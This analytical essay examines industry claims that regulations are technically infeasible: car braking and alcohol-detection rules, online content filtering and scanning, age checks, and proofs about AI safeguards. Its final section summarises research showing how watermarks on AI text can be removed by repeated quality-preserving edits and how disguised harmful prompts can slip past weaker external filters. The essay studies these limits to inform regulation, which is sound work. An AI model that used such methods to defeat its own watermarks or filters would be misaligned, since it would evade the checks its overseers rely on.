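Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver has not braked or has braked too weakly. In 2016, manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make a low-speed version standard. About 90 percent of the light vehicles they built in 2022 had it. But the promise did not cover speeds above 40 km/h, and most deaths occur at those higher speeds.

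NHTSA went much further in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires every new car and light truck to avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in track tests at up to 100 km/h, and to avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. Under the proposed version, most of which NHTSA adopted, the car had to brake by itself at up to 80 km/h, and the tester also applied the brakes in the fastest tests. The deadline was September 2029 for most manufacturers and a year later for small ones.

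NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It first assumed that better software would be enough, but after manufacturers objected, it accepted that 5 percent of vehicles would need a second radar and added about $72 million for this. It also extended the lead time to five years, from the three to four it had proposed. Some carmakers had asked for eight.

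The carmakers still called the automatic emergency braking rule infeasible. John Bozzella, the head of their trade association, told Congress that it was "practically impossible with available technology", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025). He recommended the European standard, which allows a system to reduce the severity of a collision instead of preventing it.

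The association's best evidence came from NHTSA, the regulator. In its 2023 tests, only one vehicle avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it still failed at least one run of the hardest test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, had reported that some existing systems could avoid every collision, but it had tested only six vehicles, at no more than 70 km/h, and three of them had hit the target at least once.

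NHTSA replied that the successful vehicle cost less than the average new car and that its manufacturer had not designed it to meet the rule. The vehicle hit the target in three of five runs in which the car ahead braked suddenly, each time at about 5 km/h or less, and avoided contact in all other tests. The agency also cited rapid progress across the market. In the insurers' test, in which vehicles approach a stationary car at 70 km/h, the share that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024.

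Suppliers disagreed about whether the requirement was feasible. Adasky and Luminar, which make advanced sensors and stood to gain from the rule, said current technology could avoid all contact in the tests. ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis called the requirement impracticable. ZF and Aptiv sell safety systems too, so their doubts carry more weight, although they might have feared blame if their products failed.

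### Whether one near-success proves feasibility for a fleet

The test vehicle is good evidence against the broad reading of Bozzella's claim. An inexpensive car with sensors and brakes already on the market had passed nearly all the tests, five to six years before the deadline. A second vehicle avoided contact in all five runs of the test that the first had failed at 80 km/h. So for each test there was an existing car that could pass it, although no car had passed them all.

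Repeatability is a harder problem because the rule allows no failed runs. The carmakers asked NHTSA to let a vehicle pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. If a car avoids the target 90 percent of the time and its runs are independent, it has about a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of succeeding in all seven, as the rule requires, and about a 97 percent chance of succeeding in at least five.

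Five runs are also too few to measure reliability, because two successes in five are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. NHTSA was right that the car came close, since it was barely moving when it hit the target. But a manufacturer must certify that every vehicle it sells complies, so it needs a system that stops with room to spare.

Other models may be harder to fix. NHTSA had little data on how heavier vehicles performed in automatic braking tests, and it relied partly on ordinary brake tests, in which most vehicles stopped in much less distance than the law allowed. The carmakers correctly objected that in those tests a person presses the pedal and no sensors are involved. But the results do show that most vehicles' brakes are powerful enough and that the remaining work is on detection and control.

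Like GM's rapid progress in 1973, the rise from 10 to 56 percent is encouraging because it shows that many manufacturers can improve quickly, which a single good car cannot show. But it comes from one test at one speed, and the vehicles from the two model years may not be comparable. At the same deceleration, a car needs about 31 percent more distance to stop from 80 km/h than from 70, so its sensors must recognise the danger from farther away. The figure also doesn't cover braking for pedestrians in the dark.

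The combined evidence made compliance by 2029 plausible for many models. It did not show that every manufacturer could comply with every model, and NHTSA did not think the law required such proof. The agency's reading of "practicable" is similar in this respect to the test for the workplace lead limit. However, a foundry that missed the lead limit could use respirators instead, while a carmaker may not sell a model that fails the standard.

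### Braking for no reason

A braking system can also fail by stopping the car when there is nothing to hit, a false positive that can cause a collision from behind. Carmakers argued that a no-contact rule would increase false positives because systems would have to brake earlier, on weaker evidence. In the association's simulation of a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond. Toyota added that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do.

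NHTSA answered that none of the petitioners had supplied data showing that false positives would become more common. NHTSA had no such data either, so its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same. The rule includes two tests for false braking, and NHTSA said it could order recalls to deal with other cases. It added that the rule's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, and so would still far exceed them if false braking caused a few extra collisions.

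That margin is a good reason to think the rule is worthwhile, but it doesn't test the technical claim. A system can avoid every target if it brakes at the slightest sign of an obstacle, so a car's success on the track is convincing only if the same car, with the same settings, rarely brakes unnecessarily on ordinary roads. Carmakers hold most of the data on how often their systems brake unnecessarily, so they were in a good position to prove the problem was as serious as they claimed, if it was.

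The association compared false braking to the injuries from early airbags. NHTSA rejected the comparison, saying that the airbag standard had required a dangerous force, while no part of the braking rule requires a car to stop without cause. The distinction is less clear than NHTSA suggested, because if a car must decide whether to brake before the evidence is certain, some wrong decisions may be unavoidable with a given set of sensors. Better sensors would reduce these errors, but NHTSA did not estimate their cost separately.

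Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact with pedestrians at up to 10 km/h. The vehicle that nearly passed NHTSA's tests would have met this version of the rule. NHTSA calculated that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians a year, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and 1 more death. It valued this loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the rule's benefits to pedestrians. NHTSA refused because it considered it unacceptable for a car to hit a pedestrian at any speed, which is a judgment about safety rather than feasibility.

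### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The carmakers' association asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the rule on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. That February, the government had the case paused while it reviewed the rule. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown reported in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the case was still on hold and that the government was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

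On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to September 2032. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a new one, although NHTSA's headline, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound final. The proposal keeps the no-contact requirement, but NHTSA is asking for data on whether that requirement is practicable and how often systems brake without cause.

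Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The insurers' 70 km/h test left out these conditions, so the new results do not contradict the earlier improvement, but they weaken the inference NHTSA drew from it. The announcement gives no pass rates, and without them nobody can judge whether the shortfall justifies a two-year delay.

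Safety groups called the delay unnecessary. The Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that the industry had more than five years to comply. The 90 percent figure does not rebut the carmakers' objection, because most of those systems were built to a much easier standard. The argument about time is stronger, since nearly three years remain before the original deadline and most of the work is on software.

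### A device to stop drunk drivers

The regulator itself, NHTSA, has said that alcohol detection technology is not ready. A law of November 2021 ordered NHTSA to issue a rule within three years, with a possible extension of up to three more, requiring new passenger vehicles to have technology that prevents drunk driving. The technology must either monitor how a person drives or measure the alcohol in the driver's blood, and prevent or limit use of the car if it detects impairment. In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes involving a driver over the usual legal limit of 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood.

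Courts already order convicted drunk drivers to install a device that measures alcohol and blocks the ignition. It works, but the driver has to blow into it before every journey. The 2021 law requires a system that works "passively", without any action by the driver, and this requirement accounts for much of the difficulty.

Since 2008, NHTSA and a group of carmakers have been developing sensors that would measure alcohol from a driver's normal breathing or the touch of a finger. Several states have tried a version in official vehicles, but the driver still has to direct a breath at the sensor. Other companies use cameras to look for signs of intoxication in a driver's eyes and face. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, concluded that no commercial product could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

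The agency also has no finished test for such a product. An objective standard has to let a manufacturer know for certain, when it certifies a vehicle, whether the vehicle will pass. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but no production cars have passive alcohol sensors to try it on. NHTSA has not decided what a car should do if it detects impairment while being driven, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

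### The arithmetic of false alarms

NHTSA's main argument concerns errors. Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. The report warns that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually, by stopping sober drivers or failing to stop drunk ones. The plain calculation gives a larger number:

227 billion × 0.001 = 227 million.

That is about one error a year for every American driver. Accuracy would have to be about 99.99 percent for the total to be in the tens of millions.

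Nearly all of these errors would be false positives, because drunk driving is rare among all the trips that the system would check. This frequency is known as the base rate. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one trip in 1,800. Suppose that each episode is one trip, and that the system is right 99.9 percent of the time for both drunk and sober drivers. It would correctly stop about 126.9 million drunk drivers and miss 127,000. It would also stop 0.1 percent of the 226.9 billion sober trips, or about 226.9 million. The share of alarms that are correct is then

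126.9 ÷ (126.9 + 226.9) ≈ 36 percent.

Almost two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober. The result changes quickly with accuracy:

| Accuracy for both groups | Drunk trips missed | Sober trips stopped | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.3 million | 2.3 billion | 5% |
| 99.9% | 127,000 | 227 million | 36% |
| 99.99% | 12,700 | 23 million | 85% |
| 99.999% | 1,270 | 2.3 million | 98% |

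The percentage of alarms that are correct depends on how often people try to drive drunk. If they do so twice as often as estimated, 53 percent of alarms would be correct at 99.9 percent accuracy. If the device deterred people from trying to drive drunk, the percentage would fall, because a smaller share of trips would involve alcohol.

More importantly, a breath or touch sensor is probably more likely to misclassify a driver just below the legal limit than one who has drunk nothing and is far from it. Suppose 1 percent of trips involve drivers who have drunk alcohol but are below the limit, and the system wrongly stops 1 percent of those trips but only one in 100,000 of the rest. It would make about 25 million false stops, close to a tenth of the previous figure. Applying a single accuracy rate to all sober drivers can therefore make a sensor look much worse than it would be in use. This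 argument is weaker for cameras, which might mistake tiredness or illness for drunkenness in people who have drunk nothing.

A second measurement could also reduce false stops. If two readings had independent errors, and the car stopped only when both showed alcohol, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would fall to one in a million, or about 227,000 false stops a year. But the errors may not be independent, since the cause of the first error, such as alcohol on a passenger's breath, may still be present at the second reading.

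### What the campaigners answer

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, says the technology already exists. Its briefing, *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, cites an insurance institute estimate that the mandate would save more than 10,000 lives a year. The government and carmakers have spent over $100 million on the breath and touch sensors, and the developers gave manufacturers a design for the breath system in 2025. MADD estimates that the breath system will initially cost $150 to $200 a car. It expects camera systems to cost as little as a few dollars, because many cars already have the cameras and would need only new software.

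The briefing also lists companies with products. Seeing Machines announced in September 2025 that its cameras could detect alcohol impairment. In January 2026 Smart Eye said a Japanese carmaker would build its system into two models in 2028. An order from a carmaker is better evidence than a supplier's announcement, because the carmaker risks its own money and reputation. Such an order weakens any claim that the industry has nothing to install.

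None of this addresses the argument about error rates. MADD gives no figures for how often the systems stop sober drivers or miss drunk ones, and NHTSA knows of no technology that is even claimed to come close to 99.9 percent. A product for sale in 2028 might also only warn the driver. Sober drivers can ignore an occasional mistaken warning, but the law requires a system that can prevent or limit driving, and a car that won't start could leave someone stranded.

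American drivers have rejected a similar device before. For the 1974 model year, the government allowed carmakers to install an interlock that kept a car from starting until its occupants fastened their seat belts. Many owners disconnected the interlock, and Congress soon abolished the requirement, as Abeles recounts. Those interlocks annoyed people even when they worked, so a device that often stopped sober drivers would probably fare worse.

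NHTSA's report is nevertheless weak support for waiting indefinitely. The agency has not decided what accuracy it would accept, so developers have no target to meet. Its view that no system is reliable enough relies partly on industry experts. The agency has also missed a legal deadline, and the report gives it a chance to excuse the delay.

Road trials could supply the missing evidence. If a system makes no false stops in 3,000 independent trips by sober drivers, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its false positive rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such trips without a false stop. A fleet of 500 cars making four trips a day could complete them in five months, though the drivers would have to include people who had drunk a little but were below the limit. Researchers would need separate tests with drunk volunteers on a closed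 track to find out how many the system misses.

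## Content moderation: expert panels, filters and encrypted messages

Alcohol sensors are not yet accurate enough to put in every car. Websites and messaging services have similar trouble with accuracy when a law requires them to find or block illegal content. They also object that a filter would damage other things people value, such as privacy or free expression, and they tend to call both problems infeasibility. Engineering tests can show whether anyone can build a filter and how much damage a particular design does, but not whether the filter is worth that damage.

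### Yahoo and the auctions of Nazi objects

In 2000, people in France could open auctions of Nazi objects on Yahoo's American site. Displaying such objects is an offence in France, and two French groups, one against racism and one representing Jewish students, sued. In May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible any access" to the auctions. Yahoo replied that this was technically impossible, that any attempt would cost enough to endanger the company, and that access controls would compromise the internet as a space of liberty.

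Gomez appointed three experts: François Wallon from France, the British programmer Ben Laurie, and Vinton Cerf, an American who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. Every computer online has a numerical IP address, which usually reveals the company that provides the connection. The experts' findings appear in the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000). An association of French internet providers told them that 20.57 percent of its members' connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French. A survey had found that 87 percent of home users were customers of those members. The share of French users whom Yahoo could identify was therefore about

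0.87 × (1 − 0.2057) ≈ 69 percent,

which the experts rounded to 70. Most of the exceptions came from multinational providers. Customers of AOL in France, for example, appeared to be in Virginia.

Wallon and Laurie proposed that Yahoo ask everyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality, either when they opened the auction site or when they searched for the word "Nazi". They estimated that address checks and declarations together would filter out nearly 90 percent of French users. To get from the 70 percent identified by address to 90 percent, two-thirds of the remaining French users would have to tell the truth, and the order cites no evidence about how many would.

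The experts cautioned that their answer applied only to the auction site. Yahoo could not hide an object unless the seller had described it as Nazi, although many sellers did because it helped the sale. Users could also conceal their location with an anonymizing service, and the experts had no evidence that the 70 percent figure would hold. Cerf dissented from the plan to question users, arguing that they could lie, that many would consider the question an invasion of privacy, and that Yahoo would have to ask people all over the world to comply with one French ruling. Soon after the decision, Laurie published an apology in which he called the measures inaccurate and easy to evade.

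Some press coverage barely mentioned these doubts. E-Commerce Times' *Yahoo! Can Censor Auctions, Experts Say* quoted Wallon as saying it was "very simple" to filter such searches once Yahoo knew a user was in France.

On 20 November Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about €15,000) for each day of delay. His best evidence was that Yahoo already showed advertisements in French to visitors from France on the same auction site. Yahoo called this technology crude, and Gomez answered that, if so, the company was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers. He added that Yahoo could refuse to let sellers deliver the objects to French addresses, and that it already banned sales of live animals, cigarettes and human organs. He rejected the claim about cost because Yahoo had produced no convincing study.

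The May order had required Yahoo to make access impossible, but Gomez now accepted measures that would miss at least one French user in ten. Instead of writing a percentage into the order, he appointed Wallon to report on compliance, so Yahoo knew which methods to use but not how well they had to work.

Nobody found out whether the filter would have reached 90 percent. Yahoo removed the objects in January 2001, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD. Removing them was easy, but it also took the auctions away from Americans, who had a legal right to see them. In November 2001 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred American courts from enforcing the French order. An appeals court later dismissed the case on other grounds.

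Yahoo's claim was true of the order as first worded, because no method could identify every French user, but false of the order as Gomez applied it. Cerf's objection about privacy was separate, and a more accurate way of locating users would not have answered it.

### Copyright filters and parody

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms such as YouTube directly liable when users upload protected works without permission. SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government's action against Article 17* (2022) explains that a platform can escape liability only by monitoring uploads and keeping out works that the rights holders do not want shown. Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul this requirement. It argued that platforms would have no choice but to use filters, and that the filters would block lawful speech. It did not argue that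 platforms could not build them.

Most copyright filters work by matching. A rights holder supplies a recording, the software reduces it to a digital fingerprint, and the platform compares every upload with its collection of fingerprints. Matching can find a song even if someone has compressed the file or added noise. But 20 seconds of a film will produce the same match in a pirated copy, a critical review and a parody, and the last two may be lawful. More accurate matching would not distinguish them, because the match is correct in all three cases. A modern AI model can recognise many parodies, but the file doesn't show whether the uploader has a licence, and judges disagree about what counts as parody.

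YouTube has published figures on Content ID, a matching system it introduced long before the directive. In the first half of 2021, the system made about 722 million copyright claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million and won about 60 percent of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims, or 0.3 percent, were wrong. The true share is probably higher, since many people do not know they can dispute a claim or are afraid to. But most claims leave the video online and only redirect its advertising income to the rights holder.

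The CJEU accepted much of Poland's description of the technology but upheld the directive in April 2022. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the judges saw no current alternative to automatic filtering. The CJEU's *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022) held that the requirement limits freedom of expression but is lawful because the directive contains enough safeguards. According to the court's press release, the CJEU does not allow filters that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content.

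The main safeguard is the directive's wording, which requires platforms only to make "best efforts" to block protected works but requires without qualification that lawful uploads stay available. The court read the second duty as the stricter one. A platform therefore does not have to block an upload if it would need to make its own legal assessment to know whether the upload was unlawful. Users can complain when their uploads are blocked, and a person must review the decision.

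So the claim that filters cannot judge parody was largely true, and the court responded by limiting what platforms had to block. Some piracy will get through as a result. Germany went further and replaced part of the judgment with a length limit, which software can check. Under its 2021 law, a platform generally may not automatically block a clip of up to 15 seconds if the user has combined it with other material, has taken less than half of the original work, and makes no significant money from it. However, a clip within the limit is not always lawful, and a longer one may be.

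### Known images and new ones

Companies that scan messages for child sexual abuse material use matching too. The software converts a picture into a short code called a hash and compares it with a list of hashes. Under the rules in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), the list has to come from an organisation that acts against child abuse and has verified the original images. Someone has already judged the original images illegal, so the software only has to recognise them. Parody doesn't cause problems here, because these images are illegal in almost any context.

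A classifier that looks for abuse images not on a list of known ones has to judge what each picture shows and how old the person in it is. Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal* describes an open letter of September 2025 whose signatories knew of no evidence that AI could do this accurately enough for law enforcement. They gave the example of pictures that teenagers send each other consensually. Illegal images are also very rare among all the pictures people send, so even a low rate of false positives could produce far more false reports than correct ones. Matching pictures against the list can fail too, because according to the letter, minor changes to a known image can get it past the best detectors.

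The letter's signatories concluded that detecting known and new material among hundreds of millions of users with acceptable accuracy was "simply not feasible", and Muffett's *it is simply not feasible to perform detection* takes its title from that phrase. The claim came from scientists, most of whom had no product to protect, so it deserves more trust than the same words from a messaging company. But it combines detecting known material with detecting new material, two tasks of very different difficulty, and does not define acceptable accuracy.

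The Canadian Centre for Child Protection had answered a similar letter in 2023. It said that radar guns and sniffer dogs also make mistakes, and that society handles this by checking before punishing anyone. It added that companies had used the matching program PhotoDNA for years without the predicted "false positive apocalypse". The Centre also asked how the researchers could forecast millions of errors a day while complaining that nobody had openly evaluated the technology. These are fair points about known images, but PhotoDNA's record is weak evidence about classifiers, which make a different kind of mistake. Better evidence may be coming, because the European rules require companies that scan to publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use. The first reports are due six months after the rules took effect.

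### Scanning before encryption

All of this works only if the company can see the pictures. With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages, so the company can't scan the pictures on its own computers. It could instead have the sender's phone check each picture before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning. The phone alerts the company or the authorities if it finds a match, and otherwise reveals little or no information.

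In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Apple would examine an account only after about 30 matches, and it put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the matching program from Apple's software and produced two different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such tricks. It abandoned the plan in December 2022. The episode is good evidence that a phone can do the scanning. It is also evidence that people can study a detector installed on their phones and look for ways to fool it.

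Security researchers' deeper objection is that the software would search for whatever was on its list, which users could not check because it consists of hashes. A government could order the company to add political images or leaked documents. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a group of cryptographers who argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device.

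Two British officials disagreed in a 2022 paper that gave their own views, *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson held a similar post at its parent agency, GCHQ, which intercepts communications for the government. They wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not work safely in many situations. They divided online child abuse into several types of harm and argued that each needed its own safeguards. Several independent child-protection groups could jointly control the list of images, so that no single government could secretly add one.

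Joint control protects well against secret additions, but less well against a government that openly passes a law requiring companies to search for something else. No software design can rule that out. Levy and Robinson worked for agencies with an interest in access to messages, and some of their critics worked for companies with an interest in selling privacy. Even so, both sides could largely agree about what the software can do and still disagree about how far to trust future governments.

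Whether scanning is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, as the researchers state, depends partly on how the term is defined. If end-to-end encryption means that nobody can read a message in transit, a phone can scan a picture and still encrypt it properly. If it means that no outsider ever learns anything about the contents, any system that reports a match fails to meet the definition, however well engineers build it. Most people who choose an encrypted service probably expect the second kind of protection.

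### What "technically feasible" means in the UK

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows the communications regulator, Ofcom, to order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. While Parliament was debating the bill, the encrypted services WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. On 6 September 2023 a junior minister, Lord Parkinson, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy.

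The government left the power in the bill, although some newspapers reported a retreat. Before Ofcom can use it, ministers must approve accuracy standards, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit a technology that meets them. Ofcom must also obtain an expert's report on the service and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. It began consulting on the standards in December 2024. If no technology qualifies, Ofcom can order a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find one, which makes the Act partly a technology-forcing rule.

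The minister did not explain what the technology must preserve to count as feasible. Something like Apple's system might pass if a phone only has to match known images accurately, but perhaps no system could ever pass if the phone must also keep every message confidential from outsiders. An accreditation laboratory can measure false positives and false negatives, but it has no test for whether the loss of privacy is acceptable. Under the Act, Ofcom has to decide that when it considers whether an order is proportionate.

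### The European negotiations

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, would have allowed authorities to order the scanning of encrypted messages. EU governments and the European Parliament have argued about it since. Meanwhile, temporary rules have let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

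Those rules lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the two sides could not agree on an extension. In July the Parliament voted to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the replacement, as reported in Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026). The new temporary rules exclude these messages and run until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

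Negotiators had also provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the permanent law. A document leaked on 1 December 2026 put that in doubt. The Irish government, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The German bar association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. On the same day, Breyer (2026) publicised a letter from nearly 600 scientists against indiscriminate scanning in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Important points were still open on 2 December, and the negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December.

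No new engineering result explains these shifts. In November France's representative described giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to the Parliament, which suggests that France did not consider the scanning impossible.

### Age checks in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Before the rule took effect, the government paid for a trial of the available age-checking technology. The trial covered more than 60 products from 48 suppliers, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some products check an identity document, some infer a person's age from other records, and some estimate it from a face.

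Estimating age from a face is the most convenient method because the user only has to take a selfie. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports how often face-estimation systems were wrong when they had to decide whether someone was at least 16:

| True age | Under-16s wrongly allowed | Older users wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25.2% | |
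| 13 | 38.3% | |
| 14 | 59.4% | |
| 15 | 73.3% | |
| 16 | | 13.9% |
| 17 | | 8.7% |
| 18 | | 2.4% |
| 19 | | 6.3% |
| 20 | | 4.0% |
| 21 and over | | 1.4% |

The figures combine results from six suppliers. The testers left out two more because they thought those suppliers' consistently poor results would skew the sample unfairly. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what good products can do, but it makes the market as a whole look better than it is. The report is also careless in places. Its text gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly blocked as 8.5 percent, but its table gives 13.9 percent.

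The high error rate for 15-year-olds is partly due to the narrow margin, but the systems must also have tended to overestimate their age. Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed, and fewer than half would have if overestimates and underestimates had been equally common. Suppliers may be able to correct this, but doing so would also block more 16-year-olds.

The testers write that expecting face estimation to enforce an exact age limit is a misunderstanding. They recommend a buffer, where the platform accepts people who look well over the limit, refuses those who look well under it, and sends everyone in between to a second check. For a limit of 16, wrong acceptances approached zero only at an estimated age of 19 or 20, and wrong refusals only below 12 or 13. Nearly every teenager whose age is in question would therefore need the second check, which may mean showing a passport or other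 document. Many 16-year-olds don't have one, and asking for one reduces the privacy that was the main attraction of estimating age from a face.

A platform can therefore enforce the age limit quite accurately by demanding documents, or preserve more privacy by accepting more errors. The Australian parliament made part of that choice by forbidding platforms to accept only government identification as proof of age. Fairness is also a concern, because some systems were less accurate for users who were not white, and suppliers' training data included few Indigenous Australians.

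The government announced that the trial had found age checks "practical and achievable". *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, by the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, draws nearly the opposite conclusion and emphasises "significant gaps and margins of error". Both readings have support in the data, which show that platforms have some means of checking age but that a selfie cannot reliably separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds.

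The first published result of the rule came in January 2026, when the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to children under 16. This is strong evidence that the platforms could act on a large scale within weeks, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. The total is well above the roughly 2.5 million Australians aged 8 to 15, so it must include many second accounts, disused accounts or mistakes. It also does not show how many children kept an account or opened a new one, or how many older users lost theirs. To measure that, researchers would have to survey teenagers whose ages they know independently of the platforms' checks.

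## Impossibility proofs and demands for perfect AI safeguards

In the disputes over filters and age checks, measured error rates were the best evidence. AI developers can also cite mathematical proofs that a safeguard is impossible. No later invention can overturn a correct proof, but the proof applies only under its assumptions, which may not match the situation a rule addresses. The best-known proofs about AI safeguards show roughly that, whatever a developer builds, some attack or question will defeat it. They don't show how often a safeguard fails against the people likely to attack it, which is what a regulator usually needs to know.

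### Watermarks that nobody can remove

A watermark in AI-generated text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software with the right key can detect. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) studied "strong" watermarks, which an attacker cannot remove without noticeably damaging the text or image. The paper assumed that the attacker can tell whether an altered version is still as good as the original, and can make small random changes that often preserve the quality. It also assumed that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into practically any other.

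Under those assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a watermarked answer, and rejects those that lower its quality, ends up with what is effectively a random choice among the good answers to the same prompt. The result has almost no connection to the original answer, so a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts will flag only about 1 percent of these. The attacker doesn't need the watermark key. The attack also removed several published watermarks in practice, with little loss of quality.

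The proof does not apply to a mark that only has to survive ordinary handling. Cropping a picture or rewording a paragraph once makes far fewer changes than the proof requires. A propagandist with one important forgery may think hundreds of rounds of editing worthwhile, but most people who share AI images will not bother. A developer could therefore cite the proof against a rule that demanded permanent marks, but it would be a poor excuse under the EU's AI Act for a mark that disappears when someone compresses the file.

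### Filters that catch every harmful request

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that check a prompt before the model receives it. They proved that for some models, no such filter can be reliable if it is a separate program with less computing power than the model. An attacker can disguise a harmful request so that the model can recover it but the filter lacks the computing power to tell it from a harmless one. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as experts believe. They also proved a related result for filters that check a model's output.

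The assumption about computing power is fairly realistic. Developers want filters that use much less computing power than the model, because a filter as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each request. But the researchers proved only that vulnerable models exist, not that every model on sale is vulnerable, and they did not estimate how many attackers could exploit the weakness. Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, or monitor its internal computations, and the proof covers neither method. The researchers concluded that external filters cannot make a model safe by themselves, which is a reason to supplement the filters with other safeguards rather than drop them.

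A proof that no filter can catch every harmful request must assume that the filter also has to let harmless requests through, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every harmful one.

### Models that never state falsehoods

Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model states something false as though it were true. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no model can avoid hallucinating completely. They treated a model as a computer program that answers questions, and counted any answer that differs from the correct one as a hallucination.

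The proof centres on an old method called diagonalisation. Suppose someone lists all possible models and all possible questions, then invents a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. A slightly more elaborate construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

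Infinitely many errors can still be very few in practice. A model that was wrong only about questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. The proof also depends on choosing the correct answers after seeing what the models will output. Nobody can choose the facts of arithmetic that way, so the proof does not rule out a calculator that adds correctly.

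*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is more relevant to a rule that limits error rates, because it proves a result about how often models hallucinate. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things are true. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper shows that a calibrated model will hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appeared only once in its training data. If that share is 20 percent, a developer has good grounds for objecting to a hallucination limit of 1 percent for such a model.

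But the model could decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Suppose a model knows the answers to 800 of 1,000 questions, guesses the other 200 and gets 20 of those right. It makes 180 false statements. If it declines those 200, it makes none, and the user loses 20 correct answers. Getting a model to recognise which 200 it doesn't know is a difficult engineering problem, but none of these proofs shows that it is insoluble.

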